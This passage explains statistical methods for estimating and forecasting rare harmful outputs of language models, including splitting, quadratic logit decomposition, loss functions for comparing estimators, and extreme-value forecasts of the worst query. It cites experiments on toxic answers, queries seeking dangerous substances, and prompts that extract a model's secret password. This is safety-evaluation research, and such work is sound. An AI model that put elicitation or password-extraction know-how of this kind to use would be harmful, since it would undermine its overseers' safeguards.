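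Wu and Hilton tested a milder version, quadratic logit decomposition. It takes the model's final internal activations for n random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target token. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking each one individually. Suppose a failure requires two extremes, one in each part, that each occur in 1 of 10,000 inputs. The real samples would contain about six or seven of each, very probably never together, while the artificial samples would contain about 43 with both.

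A method based on a model's internals beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling. Hilton said in October 2025 that such methods were still behind, and that his group had moved to theoretical work on simpler networks. The group conjectures that a method that reasons from a network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) cites a later study in which such methods could outperform sampling, including on rare events, but that study used networks with random weights, not trained language models.

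### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. Each case gets a score for how close it comes to failing, and the method sets a series of levels, L₁, L₂ and so on, up to the point of failure. Then

P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ if it is ≥ L₁) × …

Nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a combined probability of one in a billion, and a thousand samples are plenty to estimate each step's probability.

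Adaptive splitting chooses the levels as it goes. It draws a population of cases, sets a level that some of them exceed, discards the rest and replaces them with copies of those that remain. It then changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that would take a copy below the level, and repeats these steps with a higher level.

Parulekar and Liu do this with the internal activations of the same three small models, for target tokens with probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Their score is the target token's lead over the strongest competing token, so a "failure" occurs when the score reaches zero. The random moves must stay among plausible activations, which requires a fitted distribution. They chose one with heavier tails than the normal distribution, because normal versions had a median loss about five times as high during tuning. Even so, they traced some severe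 underestimates to a mismatch in the tails. Small errors can also compound. If the estimate for each of nine steps is 20% too low, the product is 87% too low.

Liu and colleagues apply a method related to splitting to answers that a model is still writing. Suppose the model starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and pauses after a few words. Ten of the answers look like they might turn toxic. The method continues with 500 copies drawn from those ten and 500 drawn from the other 990, and divides each group's total weight evenly among its copies. Each copy from the first group then has a weight of 0.00002, so if five of them turn out toxic and no other copies do, the estimated probability of a toxic answer is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

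Every word still comes from the original model, and the estimate is unbiased whatever the grouping. But a bad grouping wastes samples. For one prompt to a small story-writing model, the reference rate of toxic stories was 12 in a million. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the rate itself, so a developer could learn little from one run.

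Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 44 to 289 per million. Two importance-sampling methods, which draw from a substitute distribution, gave estimates about 60% too low when the old samples were reused, because those samples concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure. The estimates from splitting were off by 14% at most. Anyone who keeps old importance samples as evidence of safety would have to draw new ones when the definition of harm changes.

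### When an estimator that errs high is better

Comparing estimators requires a rule for how bad each error is. Squared error is useless here, because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Here p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The loss depends only on their ratio, penalises underestimates more heavily and is infinite if the estimate is zero. Many of Wu and Hilton's methods often returned zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

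Their own rule measures the loss as

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q

The integral adds up the cost of moving from the truth to the estimate. Errors near zero cost more, and α controls how much more. The tiny number ε keeps the loss finite for an estimate of zero, and the factor in front makes a tenfold error count about equally at any level of rarity. When α is 2 and ε is 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. When α is 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor cost the same. These are the losses with ε = 0:

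| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |

The best method depended on α. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The importance-sampling methods often failed to find any suitable input for those tokens and returned zero.

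A fair scoring rule can favour an estimator that errs high. The rule is fair in the sense that somebody who knows the true rate gets the lowest loss by reporting it. But suppose a developer is unsure, and thinks the rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. With α = 1.5, the report with the lowest expected loss is one in 10 million, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. With α = 2, it is about one in 200,000, the ordinary average of the two rates.

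The ordinary average is the right figure for anyone who cares about the number of failures. If a billion runs have an even chance of producing about 10,000 failures or about one, the developer should expect about 5,000 on average. A reported probability of one in 10 million would imply only 100. So an estimate that looks fifty times too high on a logarithmic scale can be the right one for planning.

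That isn't a reason to trust quadratic logit decomposition, however. Its upward bias seems to come from treating parts of the activations as independent when they aren't, and the example of the 20 features shows that the same mistake can make an estimate far too low.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer who has tested a thousand queries may want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each query's elicitation probability, P, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that has never produced a bad answer has a P. Researchers can estimate it by sampling repeatedly or, when the behaviour is one specific answer, compute it directly from the model.

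Jones and colleagues convert each probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line at high enough scores. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

In an invented example, 1 in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. On a straight line, ln P then shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

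| Share of queries | Elicitation probability at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | observed |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | observed |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, some with only 100 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. They were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time, so typical queries are a poor guide to the worst ones.

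Small risks can also add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed answer as a substitute for the probability of any harmful answer, because it takes less computation. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead and could still forecast the worst query fairly well. But they split their 7,725 rewritten queries at random, so nearly every original query had versions on both sides of the split, and the forecasts would probably be less accurate for real users. Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so neither result shows what happens when people start asking different things.

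### A type of failure missing from the test set

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, derived mathematically when the straight-line forecast overestimates or underestimates risk. It tends to overestimate risk for almost any practical choice of sample sizes, even if the true tail is straight. This is probably because ten scores are a noisy sample. The noise makes the fitted line flatter than the true one, so extending it gives too high a score. Tails that fall off faster than the line assumes add to the overestimate, and tails that fall off more slowly partly cancel it.

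The dangerous exception is a rare type of high-risk query that the test set happens to lack. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a simulated agent that had to cross a grid. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps and the rest had none. On average, a test set contained 0.15 trapped layouts and a deployment set contained about three. The chance that trapped layouts would be missing from the test but present in deployment was therefore roughly 82%, and in that case the test scores would not reflect the danger.

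They also gave a language model a secret password and tested how likely various prompts were to extract it. In one illustration, the line fitted to ordinary prompts gave a worst-case probability of about 35%. The true figure was about 93%, because the larger set of prompts included a few of a much more effective kind.

A thousand test queries can miss a type of query that makes up 0.3% of traffic, yet that type would appear about 3,000 times in a million conversations. Extrapolation can predict how a known type of failure will grow with scale, but for a type that is absent from the test, the developer has only the upper bound of 3/n that counting gives.

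Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its failures become easier to forecast. Their first attempts often did this by making the model worse, so they blocked any change that would raise a risk. In the password game, the corrected method reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. But the training data included the rare type of prompt, and the method would be much less reassuring about a type that nobody had thought to include.

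### Relying on such an estimate

Suppose a developer has run a million trials without a failure, and an estimator puts the failure rate at one in a billion. That implies one failure over the next billion runs, whereas the trials alone are consistent with up to 3,000. The difference comes entirely from the estimator's assumptions. A sensible check is to run the same estimator on harmless events in the same model whose true rates are known and similarly small, as Yang and colleagues did. Failing this check would be a good reason to ignore the estimator, but it could pass and still be wrong about the dangerous event, which may come about in ways that the harmless ones don't.

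The estimate also applies only to the distribution of inputs used to make it. A rate of one in a billion may mean that every input carries a tiny risk, or that one input in a billion always causes a failure. In the second case, anyone who finds that input can cause the failure repeatedly. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the rate over a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive. The resulting figure is meant to show whether any conditions would lead the model to do something catastrophic, and even a rough estimate could be enough for that. It does not predict how often failures will occur in ordinary use.

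For ordinary use, Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using real queries instead of test queries. A developer could then see the highest elicitation probabilities rising before a failure occurred, and the forecast would include new types of query as users began to send them. The forecast would still come too late for a failure that happens the first time somebody sends the wrong query.
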